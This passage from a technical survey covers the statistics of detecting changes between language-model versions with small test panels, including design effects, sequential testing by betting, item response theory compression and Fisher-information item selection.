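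A tester who repeats a fixed set of items can also run some items more often than others. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling. The tester runs each item a few times, estimates the standard deviation of its results, and divides the remaining runs among the items in proportion to those estimates. An item with a 50% pass rate gets about 3.6 times as many runs as an item with a 98% pass rate. This makes the average more precise, but it leaves few runs for items the baseline version passes almost every time (ceiling items), where a new failure may matter most.

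### Related items, shared judges and very small panels

The formulas assume that items vary independently, which is often false for items from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school problem into a template and makes many variants by changing the names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with 100 problems from ten templates.

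Survey statisticians estimate this inflation with the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74, so with ten problems per template the factor is 7.7, and 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less correlated, with ρ near 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects gave only as much precision as about 26 chosen at random.

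These figures describe the scores of single models. Detecting change depends on how strongly the changes on related items are correlated, which could be higher or lower. An update that breaks one variant of a problem may well break the others. Miller gives a version of the paired standard error that accounts for groups of related items.

Using another language model to grade the answers can introduce a different kind of error, because the judge's biases can shift the scores on every item in the same direction. If the judge favors the new version's style, adding items will not help. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) isolates this part of the error and shows that only adding judges reduces it.

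The 1.96 rule becomes unreliable in very small panels. It depends on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 items and found that the usual error bars were too narrow. Even with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for paired comparisons were also too narrow at small sizes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals instead.

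The rule fails most obviously when no items flip, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the versions were certain to be identical. But if a random panel of 30 items shows no flips, as much as 10% of the bank could still have flipped, at 95% confidence.

### How well small benchmarks rank models

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, used real results to measure how small a difference between models a small panel can detect. They sorted pairs of models by the difference in their scores on a full benchmark, in steps of half a point, and counted how often a small set of items put the same model ahead. The minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD) is the smallest difference at which this happened at least 80% of the time.

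They compared four methods of selecting items with two kinds of random sampling. They used published results for 366 models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and for 470 models on three other benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In each of 50 trials, they split the models at random into calibration and target models. They then chose sets of 10 to 1,000 items, using results from up to 300 calibration models where the method needed them, and ranked the target models on those items.

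With 10 items, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro, 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 points on GPQA. The best method at this size was Anchor Points, which picks items whose results resemble those of many other items. Most methods did far worse. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points, and uniform random sampling needed 20.

Models of similar strength were harder to rank. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, every method using 25 items needed a gap of at least 5 points on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. With 1,000 items, most methods could rank models 2 points apart, but 21% of the pairs were within that margin. Successive versions of one model are often less than 5 points apart. Eight of the nine average changes that Xu and Wu measured between GPT models were that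 small.

Careful selection lost its advantage at about 250 items, or 200 on GPQA, where random sampling was competitive with the other methods and every method had an MDAD of 2 points or less. At 1,000 items, Anchor Points, which groups similar items and picks one from each group, had become the worst method. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of its groups contained a single item, while a few very large groups also had only one representative each. Yauney and colleagues suspect that this imbalance caused the decline. They also tested the panels against a held-out half of each benchmark and found almost no loss of reliability when they had chosen the items from the benchmark as a whole.

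The MDAD of 2 points with 250 items is for ranking two models, while the 7.8 points in the earlier table is for detecting a change, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A panel will put the better model ahead 80% of the time if the true difference is 0.84 standard errors. Detecting a change 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate requires a difference of 2.80 standard errors, which is 3.3 times as large. Ranking has no limit on false alarms, since a panel will usually put one of two equally good models ahead. A tester using a published MDAD to plan a monitoring panel should therefore multiply it by about three.

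### Ten behaviors over twelve releases

Suppose a team tests ten behaviors on each of twelve releases, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each test. If nothing ever changes, the 120 tests will produce about six false alarms. If the tests are independent, each release has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and the team is almost certain to see one across all twelve.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The team would test each behavior at 0.5% to keep the chance of any false alarm in one release at 5%, or at about 0.04% to keep it at 5% for the whole year. Stricter limits require larger panels. If 20% of items flip, a panel needs 970 items to detect a 4-point change with a single test, and about 1,650 with ten tests and 2,370 with 120.

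The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Xu and Wu used across items, is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. A team can apply it to the ten behaviors at each release, but applying it to all 120 tests together would mean waiting until the end of the year.

A team can also keep the 5% limit and repeat any test that raises an alarm. If the repeat is independent, the expected number of false alarms falls from six to 0.3. But a test with 80% power detects a real change twice in a row only 64% of the time, so the repeat should use a larger sample. The repeat also needs new runs of the baseline version, because reusing lucky baseline results could cause the same false alarm twice.

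Combining several behaviors into one score reduces the number of tests but can hide a change in a single behavior. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found this in a simulation where quality fell on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop, while separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same budget.

### The previous version or a fixed reference

Comparing each release only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. Suppose a model loses one point with each release, and a panel of 500 items has a flip rate of 20% in every comparison. The standard error is about 2 points, so a comparison with the previous version raises an alarm only about 8% of the time, barely above the 5% expected with no change. After six releases, the model is 6 points below the original version, and a direct comparison with that version would detect the loss about 85% of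 the time.

A fixed reference has drawbacks too. After a deliberate change, the alarm may go off at every later release, and the alarm does not show which release caused the change. A fixed reference can also miss a change that a later release reverses, as happened on some of the Omni-MATH items in Xu and Wu's data. A tester can avoid most of these problems by making both comparisons and choosing a new fixed reference after each change the team accepts.

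The reference results also depend partly on chance. If the original version scored a few points too high by luck, every later release will look worse by comparison, causing false alarms in one release after another. Running the original version many times before saving its results reduces this risk, and the team only has to do those runs once.

If a language model grades the answers, the judge needs a fixed reference as well, because an update to the judge can look like a change in the model under test. Li's method keeps a fixed set of answers with human grades and has the current judge regrade them regularly. The model under test cannot affect these answers, so a shift in their grades points to a change in the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter grading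 instructions instead, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

### Testing by betting

If a tester watching for silent updates runs an ordinary test after every new answer, each check adds to the chance of a false alarm. Li applied a 5% test to a moving window of recent results each time a new one arrived, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Testing by betting lets a tester check the results as often as desired. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing how each flipped item changed, stakes half of the current wealth on a loss. The wealth is multiplied by 1.5 for a loss and by 0.5 for a gain. If the new version is as good as the old one, losses and gains are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bettor can profit only by luck. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α.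 To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the tester raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

If 80% of flips are losses, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 16 flips. For example, 13 losses and 3 gains give 1.5¹³ × 0.5³, or about 24. If 20% of items flip, it takes about 80 items to get 16 flips.

Richter and colleagues replace the fixed bet with a small neural network that learns how to bet:

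1. Send a batch of prompts to both versions and score each answer from 0 to 1 for the behavior of interest, such as toxic language.
2. Use the network to turn each score into a number φ. For every prompt, multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance.
3. If the wealth has reached 1/α, raise an alarm. If not, train the network on all the results so far and continue with the next batch.

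The network uses only earlier batches to choose each bet, which keeps the bet fair. The network can also learn to detect changes that don't affect the average. For example, a new version might give more extremely toxic answers and more perfectly harmless ones without changing the average.

The tolerance ε is the largest distance allowed between the two versions. The test measures this distance as the largest difference in average φ that a network of this kind could produce. Dividing by exp(ε) reduces the wealth a little at every prompt, so a change smaller than the tolerance gives the bettor no expected profit. With ε = 0, the test checks for any change in the distribution of scores.

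The toxicity experiments used scores from Perspective API, which estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Richter and colleagues ran the test 48 times on each of the least altered Llama 3 copies, with the tolerance set to zero, and detected the change almost 80% of the time.

They measured false alarms by comparing each original model with itself 24 times, using up to 4,000 prompts. In a version with batches of 25 prompts, the betting test raised one false alarm for Llama 3 and none for Mistral or Gemma. They also ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, an ordinary comparison of two sets of scores, after every batch. It raised two false alarms for Llama 3, none for Mistral and two for Gemma. Four false alarms versus one over 72 runs is weak evidence, so the case for betting rests mainly on its mathematical guarantee and on the much larger effect that Li found.

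To study the tolerance, the researchers trained Llama 3 further on five groups of mostly unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and rewriting questions. All five versions became more toxic. The researchers set the tolerance, ε, to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, and the test detected every version every time. The test detected a version less often as they raised ε toward that version's distance from the original. At two higher settings of ε, 3 of 24 tests flagged a change that was estimated to be within the tolerance. Because the distances are estimates, the 5% limit is less exact in practice when the tolerance is above zero.

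The choice of tolerance can determine the result. In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance, ε, to the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. This effect was small for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the test distinguished that model from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly every run after 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the effect, and so the tolerance, was about eight times as large. The test found no difference between this model and the larger Aya-23-35B in up to 600 prompts, although the average translation score was 0.123 for Aya and 0.079 for Llama.

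This test compares overall distributions, so a gain on one prompt can cancel a loss on another. With right-or-wrong scoring, the distribution is the pass rate, so the test, like an average, would miss equal numbers of gains and losses. Richter and colleagues also warn that it is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only after a particular trigger. The test often needs hundreds of prompts, which is practical for short answers but not for agent tasks that take hours.

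Betting tests still need a correction when a team tests several behaviors. A team that tests ten in parallel can divide α by ten, which raises the threshold from 20 to 200. In the simple example, the alarm would then take about 29 flips instead of 16.

A long period without change also makes a later change slower to detect. After 25 losses and 25 gains, the bettor's wealth is below 0.001. If the model then gets worse, the bettor has to recover those losses first, and the alarm takes about 55 more flips instead of 16. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points to e-detectors, related methods for finding when a change occurred. In effect, they start a new bettor at every step, so one always starts near the moment of change. These methods will eventually raise a false alarm, so the tester chooses how often to accept one. *Sequential statistical inference for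 Large Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off, in which fewer false alarms mean a longer delay in detecting a real change.

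## Compressing a benchmark with item response theory

The calculations so far assume that the tester draws the panel at random. Many published methods for shrinking a benchmark instead use the response matrix to choose the items, to predict results on the omitted items, or both. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on the problem. Several of the best-known methods use item response theory (IRT), which test designers also apply to exams such as the SAT. IRT predicts success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties.

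### Item curves

In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, an item has only a difficulty, b. A model with ability θ passes it with probability

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 88% when it is two units above. The scale is arbitrary, and testers usually set it so that the calibration models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

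Rasch curves all have the same steepness. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which controls how sharply success rises around the difficulty:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The table gives the pass probabilities for four invented items.

| Ability θ | Easy (b = −1, a = 1) | Hard (b = 1, a = 1) | Hard and sharp (b = 1, a = 3) | Hard and flat (b = 1, a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
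| −2 | 27% | 5% | under 1% | 18% |
| −1 | 50% | 12% | under 1% | 27% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 5% | 38% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 95% | 62% |

The sharp item works almost like a threshold at an ability of 1, while the flat item hardly separates strong models from weak ones.

The multidimensional model gives each test-taker several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each of them:

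P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d)))

Here d is a single number, and a larger d makes the item harder. Suppose θ₁ is skill at mathematics and θ₂ is knowledge of law. One model has abilities (2, 0) and another has (0, 2). On an item with discriminations (1.5, 0) and d = 0, the first model passes 95% of the time and the second 50%. On an item with discriminations (0.75, 0.75) and the same d, both pass 82% of the time. A one-dimensional IRT model must rank the two in a single order, so it cannot represent an item bank on which each leads in its own subject. In practice, fitted dimensions rarely have such clear meanings.

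### Assumptions and fitting

IRT assumes that a few abilities explain the whole pattern of passes and failures. It also assumes that an item's parameters are the same for every model, including future models. Finally, it assumes local independence, which means that once we know a model's abilities, its result on one item does not help predict its result on another.

Under local independence, the probability of a model's whole row in the response matrix is the product of the probabilities of its individual results. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) fits its items by marginal maximum likelihood. This method averages each row's probability over the range of abilities the model might have, multiplies the averages for all models, and searches for the item parameters that make the product largest. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) uses variational inference,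 which approximates a distribution of plausible values for every parameter, and takes the mean of each distribution as its estimate. It tries 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and keeps the number that best predicts held-out results.

Kipnis and colleagues doubt that such large IRT models can fit well, because *tinyBenchmarks* had only 395 language models to work with. Their objection that there are far more parameters than observations holds only if each language model counts as one observation. With 15 abilities, an item has 16 parameters, and about 300 calibration models supply about 300 results for it, or roughly 18 per parameter, which is still few. They used more than 5,000 language models and one ability per benchmark, but few testers have that many models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) also reports that IRT on right-or-wrong results becomes unstable when there are few calibration models.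 Its remedy for multiple-choice tests is to model which wrong option each language model chose.

The assumption that a few abilities explain performance has some support. Kipnis and colleagues estimated each model's ability on six benchmarks and found that a single factor common to these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the total score. But their thousands of models ranged from very weak to fairly strong, and much of the variation in such a group is in overall strength, while two versions of one model may differ in other ways.

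### From the response matrix to a reconstructed score

*tinyBenchmarks* compresses a benchmark as follows:

1. Fit an IRT model to the response matrix, so that each item has a short list of parameters.
2. Group items with similar parameters into as many clusters as the panel will have items.
3. Keep the item nearest the center of each cluster, and give it a weight, w, equal to the cluster's share of the bank.
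4. Run the new model on these items and estimate its ability, holding the item parameters fixed.
5. Reconstruct the score on the full bank.

*Zipbench* (2026) still follows the same steps of fitting, clustering and keeping one item per cluster. A simpler alternative to clustering is stratified sampling, in which the tester randomly draws an equal number of items from each subject.

The last step can use any of three estimates. The simplest is the weighted average of the panel results. The second, performance-IRT or p-IRT, keeps the observed results and uses the model's predicted probabilities for all the other items:

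p-IRT = (passes on the panel + sum of predicted probabilities on the other items) / N

On MMLU, with 100 of about 14,000 items in the panel, predictions account for more than 99% of the items in this sum. If the IRT model is wrong, p-IRT will be wrong too, and a larger panel will not necessarily correct it. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore blend the two estimates in generalized p-IRT, or gp-IRT:

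gp-IRT = λ × weighted average + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

λ = B² / (B² + v)

B is the typical error of the IRT predictions, estimated by fitting IRT to some calibration models and predicting the scores of others. The chance variance of the weighted average, v, is set to σ²/(4n) for a clustered panel of n items, where σ² is the average variance of results across items. The 4 reflects an assumption that clustering halves the standard error.

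In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 items in four clusters of 400, 300, 200 and 100, from easiest to hardest. The new model passes the first two representatives and fails the others, so the weighted average is 70%. At its estimated ability, it should pass 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of the items in the four clusters, which makes p-IRT 64%. If B is 5 points and σ² is 0.2, then λ is 1/6 and gp-IRT is 65%. With 100 items in the panel instead of four, λ would be 5/6, which would put most of the weight on the observed results.

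### Early results

The clustering idea came from Anchor Points, a 2023 method by Vivek and colleagues that does not use IRT. It groups items by the calibration models' confidence in the correct answer. Maia Polo and colleagues adapted it to group items by pass and fail patterns, then compared this version with IRT clustering and stratified random sampling.

With 100 items per dataset or fewer, the best methods of Maia Polo and colleagues estimated scores to within about 2 points on average on all four benchmarks they tried. On MMLU, the error was below 4 points for all but one of 99 test models. The methods also worked on the most recent models. Clustering by pass and fail patterns got worse on 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as biology or finance, but IRT clustering got only slightly worse. The researchers expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated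 ones correctly, and they recommend updating the items and parameters periodically.

*metabench* reduced six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 858. Kipnis and colleagues first removed items that more than 95% of models passed and items whose results were unrelated to the total score. They tried 10,000 random subsets to cut each benchmark to 350 items, fitted a two-parameter model, and kept the items with the most Fisher information at each ability level. They then predicted full scores from the estimated abilities with a flexible regression. The root mean square error (RMSE), an average that gives more weight to large errors, was 1.24 points for single benchmarks and 0.58 points for the overall score. By mean absolute error, *metabench* was about twice as accurate as *tinyBenchmarks*, though it used more items and far more calibration models. Removing items that nearly all models pass is sensible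 for scoring, but a tester looking for regressions may want to keep them.

### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) made the most thorough comparison in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from 83 to 448 models on each. Eighteen of the benchmarks test language, and the other is ImageNet, a set of 50,000 images to classify. In the main experiments, each new model could answer only 50 items. The researchers repeated every experiment 100 times.

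In one set of experiments, they chose 75% of the models at random for calibration and estimated the scores of the rest. In the other, they calibrated on the weakest half of the models and estimated the scores of the strongest 30%. The second setup resembles the usual situation at a company whose next model is better than its previous ones. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

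| Method | How it works | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Random sampling with regression | Random items, regression from panel results to full score | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| Random search with regression | Best of 10,000 such panels | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
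| Lasso | Regression that gives most items zero weight | 3.6 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 14.6 |
| Double optimization | Joint search for items and weights | 3.0 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Principal components | Random items, missing results filled in from a few common patterns | 3.7 | 14.9 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | Clustered items, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points, predictor | Clustered items, regression to each missing result | 3.6 | 13.4 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
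| p-IRT | Clustered items, IRT predictions | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | Blend of p-IRT and weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | Random items, average plus a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

When the new models resembled the calibration models, a regression on 50 random items cut the error of plain random sampling by 37.2%, averaged over the benchmarks, compared with 29.9% for gp-IRT. Choosing the best of 10,000 random panels increased the reduction only to 42.1%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from learning how panel results relate to the full score, and that the choice of items matters much less.

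With stronger new models, every method except AIPW did worse on average than plain random sampling. The regression methods had the largest errors because they had learned the relationship between panel results and full scores from weak models, and it did not hold for strong ones. Going from 50 to 200 items reduced the error of random sampling with regression only from 13.6 to 11.1 points. But gp-IRT was almost as accurate as random sampling at 50 items, probably because part of its estimate is an average of observed results. Its accuracy makes these findings easier to reconcile with *tinyBenchmarks*, which found that its methods worked on recent models. The newest models on a public leaderboard are also not all stronger than the older ones.

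The paper goes too far in concluding that random sampling beats every other method when it gets twice as many items, even for similar models. In the paper's own averages, random sampling has an error of 3.3 points with 100 items, while random search with regression has an error of 2.7 points with only 50 items.

### Correcting a random sample

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting, a technique that statisticians developed for missing data. The tester draws a random panel and runs the new model on it. Next, the tester fits a regression to the panel items that predicts the new model's result on an item from the calibration models' results on the same item. This regression supplies predictions for the whole bank, and the final estimate is

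panel average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on untested items − average prediction on panel items)

Suppose a new model passes 70% of a 50-item panel from a bank of 1,000. The average prediction is also 70% on the panel but 65% on the untested items, which suggests that the panel is easier than the untested items. Those items make up 95% of the bank, so the correction is 0.95 × −5, or −4.75 points, and the estimate is about 65.3%.

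AIPW uses the predictions only as a difference between two groups of items, so an error that raises every prediction equally cancels out. Even if the predictions are useless, the difference is close to zero on average because the panel is random, so the estimate stays near the panel average. A poor regression removes most of AIPW's advantage but does not introduce a large systematic error.

AIPW's advantage depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and actual results. For a small panel from a large bank, it reduces the variance by up to a fraction ρ². Zhang and colleagues found that AIPW cut the average error by 30.4% for similar models, which would require a correlation of about 0.7, and by 12.6% for stronger models, which would require about 0.5. Even for stronger models, it beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the improvement was only 2.3% with 200 items.

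Almost all the methods, including AIPW, were less accurate for models whose pattern of results differed from that of the calibration models. Random sampling did not have this weakness. A team that monitors its own model can calibrate on earlier versions, as She and Lin did with 287 past runs of one agent. Most new versions will probably resemble the earlier ones, but the versions the team most wants to catch are less likely to resemble them.

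### Later methods

Methods from 2025 and 2026 are mostly designed to select better items or to need fewer calibration models. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EssenceBench, which removes near-duplicate items and then searches for a good panel with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from random panels, then repeatedly combines the best ones and makes small random changes. With 200 items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RMSE was 0.86 points, compared with 1.76 for *metabench* and 1.95 for random panels with a fitted regression. On HellaSwag, random panels of the same size did better than *metabench*, at 1.20 points compared with 1.31. The test models covered the same range of scores as the calibration models, so these results don't show how well the method works on stronger models. The main ranking claim is also uncertain,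 because the abstract says that a 200-fold reduction keeps 95% of models within 5% of their true rank, but the body of the paper gives 10%.

In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) choose items without any past results. They had GPT-4o rate every item from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, and clustered the items by these ratings. This takes 16 calls to a language model per item, compared with about 300 to run a full set of calibration models. With 143 of 28,659 items, the mean absolute error on the 95 newest models was 2.9 points. They report that this is 63% better than random selection, which implies that random selection had an error of almost 8 points. But a simple random sample of 143 items should have an average error of at most about 3.3 points. Their random baseline therefore looks much too weak, and the method may be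 little better than random sampling at this size. It is still useful for a new or private benchmark with results from few models.

*Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limitation of pass and fail patterns. Ten calibration models can produce only 1,024 patterns, so many unlike items look the same. RepCore, the paper's method, uses the models' hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally as it produces an answer. A small network converts the ten models' states to a common format so that RepCore can cluster the items. The tester needs access to the internals of the calibration models but not of the new one. With 50 GSM8K items, the average error was 3.2 points for RepCore, 3.4 for gp-IRT, 3.7 for random sampling and 14.4 for Anchor Points. Ten calibration models are evidently too few for Anchor Points, and RepCore improves only slightly on random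 sampling.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, do not use IRT. They add items one at a time, preferring those that predict the full score well and overlap little with the items already chosen. They then fit a regression that also accounts for pairs of items. With 30 or 50 calibration models, this method predicted scores on right-or-wrong benchmarks better than Anchor Points and gp-IRT did, but gp-IRT had smaller errors when there were very few calibration models.

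The new method tends to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against using its panels for models much better or worse than the calibration models. In their separate test on stronger models, the correction used in AIPW worked best, which supports the earlier comparison. Pulling scores toward the middle also makes monitoring harder because the difference between two versions looks smaller than it is.

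### Dependent items and the effective size of a panel

Related items make a panel less precise and also violate local independence. Wang and colleagues found two GSM8K problems about the same three lockers. One gives the size of the smallest locker and asks for the largest, and the other does the reverse. Among models of the same ability, those that solve one problem are probably more likely to solve the other.

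IRT counts the same evidence twice when one item duplicates another. On a Rasch item with difficulty 0, a model of ability 2 passes 88% of the time and a model of ability 0 passes 50% of the time, so one pass makes the higher ability 1.76 times as likely relative to the lower one. Passing an exact copy of that item adds no information, but IRT multiplies the ratio by 1.76 again, to 3.1. This makes the estimated ability look more certain than it is.

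The design effect from the last section gives a rough estimate of the problem's size. If a panel of 100 items consists of 20 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5 after controlling for ability, the effective panel size is about 33 independent items.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective size. For independent items with similar variances and weights that sum to 1, the effective size is 1 / Σw². If one cluster holds 30% of the bank and 99 other clusters share the rest equally, a panel with one item per cluster has 100 items but an effective size of about 11. One flipped answer on the largest cluster's item moves the estimated score by 30 points. Yauney and colleagues found a similar imbalance in large Anchor Points panels.

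Some dependence between items helps compression, because one item can represent a cluster only if results on the cluster's items rise and fall together. Clustering also tends to keep near-duplicate items out of the panel. But the method measures this dependence using the calibration models, and the next model update can change it. The calibration models can also be near-duplicates of each other. Bean and colleagues identified 205 of the 395 models used in both *tinyBenchmarks* and *Scales++* as based on Llama, so the matrix contains fewer independent examples than rows.

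### Errors in scores and errors in differences

Nearly all of these results measure how well a panel recovers scores or rankings. A high rank correlation does not guarantee small score errors, so *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) treats score error as the main measure. Across its 70 benchmarks, four methods, including random sampling, had an average rank correlation of 0.930 when they kept 20% of the items. A high rank correlation can also hide mistakes in the order of close models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* reports a Kendall correlation of 0.85 from 41 items, which means that about 7.5% of model pairs were in the wrong order. Ling and colleagues conclude that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark.

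Neither measure requires correct predictions for individual items. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that on BIG-Bench Hard with 20 panel items, gp-IRT and RepCore had almost the same average score error, at 6.8 and 6.9 points. But gp-IRT was about 9 percentage points less accurate than RepCore at predicting whether a model would pass a given item, and these mistakes canceled out in its total score. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (2026) checks in more detail by testing whether a compressed multilingual benchmark preserves conclusions about groups of items.

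A score error also does not directly give the smallest change that a panel can detect. An average error of 2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5. If the errors for two versions are independent, the difference between their estimated scores has a standard deviation of 3.5, and a test will detect a real change 80% of the time only if the change is about 10 points or more. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the panel produces similar errors for both versions, this threshold falls to about 4.4 points. A tester has to estimate the correlation from pairs of versions that have both run the full bank, because the average error for single models does not determine it.

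## Fisher information and adaptive testing

The clustering methods in the last section choose items that represent many others. Other methods choose the items that measure a model's ability most precisely. They rate items by their Fisher information, which is how much information one observation provides, on average, about an unknown quantity. In this section that quantity is always ability, θ.

### How much one item tells about ability

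A result is informative if its probability would be quite different at a slightly different ability. To measure this, we take the logarithm of the result's probability and find how fast it changes with θ. If x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and P is the probability of a pass, the logarithm is

x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)

and its slope is

(x − P) × P′ / (P(1 − P))

where P′ is the slope of the item's curve. In the two-parameter model P′ equals aP(1 − P), so the expression reduces to a(x − P). Fisher information is the average square of this slope. The average of (x − P)² is the variance of a pass-or-fail result, P(1 − P), so

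information = a²P(1 − P)

For a given discrimination, the information is highest when the model has a 50% chance of passing, which happens when its ability equals the item's difficulty. The table gives the values for three of the invented items from the last section.

| Item | Chance of passing at θ = −1 | Information at θ = −1 | Chance of passing at θ = 1 | Information at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
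| Easy (b = −1, a = 1) | 50% | 0.250 | 88% | 0.105 |
| Hard and sharp (b = 1, a = 3) | 0.2% | 0.022 | 50% | 2.250 |
| Hard and flat (b = 1, a = 0.5) | 27% | 0.049 | 50% | 0.063 |

The sharp item is the most informative of the three for the stronger model and the least informative for the weaker one, which would almost certainly fail it. Real items behave the same way. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes one that gives 88% less information at an ability of −1, roughly Grok-3's, than at another ability level. Items that a model almost always passes also give little information about its ability. An item that it passes 98% of the time gives about one-thirteenth as much as an equally discriminating item that it passes half the time.

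Under local independence, the probabilities of separate results multiply, so their logarithms add, and so does the information. The standard error of the estimated ability is approximately

1 / √(total information)

For the model with ability 1, the sharp item alone gives a standard error of 0.67. Adding the other two items reduces it only to 0.64.

### From standard errors to detectable changes

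Suppose a panel has 25 items with a discrimination of 1.5, and their difficulties all equal the model's ability. Each item provides 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625 units of Fisher information, so the total is about 14.1 and the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.27. The other version has a similar standard error, so the standard error of the difference is 0.27 × √2, or 0.38. To be detected 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, a change must be 2.80 times the standard error of the difference, or about 1.06 on the ability scale.

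The panel can therefore reliably detect only changes of about one unit or more, where one unit is one standard deviation of the calibration models' abilities. A one-unit increase centered on the items' difficulty would raise the pass rate from 32% to 68%. Detecting a half-unit change would take about 110 items of this quality, and a quarter-unit change about 450.

The earlier formula for paired comparisons gives almost the same result. It requires about 27 items to detect a rise from 32% to 68%, if the two versions' results on each item are independent. The gain in sensitivity therefore comes from choosing sharp, well-matched items, not from the conversion of results to abilities itself.

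The standard error also depends on the model's ability. The reliable change index that Cacioli applied to test items uses the same standard error at every ability level. *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research* criticizes doing this with patients' test scores. With IRT, a smaller difference can count as reliable at ability levels where the test provides the most information, and a larger difference is needed where it provides little.

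Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, convert two ability estimates into the probability that one model is truly better than the other:

Φ((θ₁ − θ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²))

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If a new version's estimate is 0.4 lower than the baseline's and both standard errors are 0.27, the probability that the new version is less able is about 85%, and most testers would want more evidence before reporting a regression.

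### Choosing a fixed panel by information

An item gives different amounts of information about different models, so a tester who wants one panel for all of them has to combine these amounts. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, describe three ways to do so. The simplest adds up each item's information over all the calibration models and keeps the items with the highest totals. A greedy rule builds the panel one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of the calibration models' standard errors:

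Σ over models of 1 / √(information from the items chosen so far)

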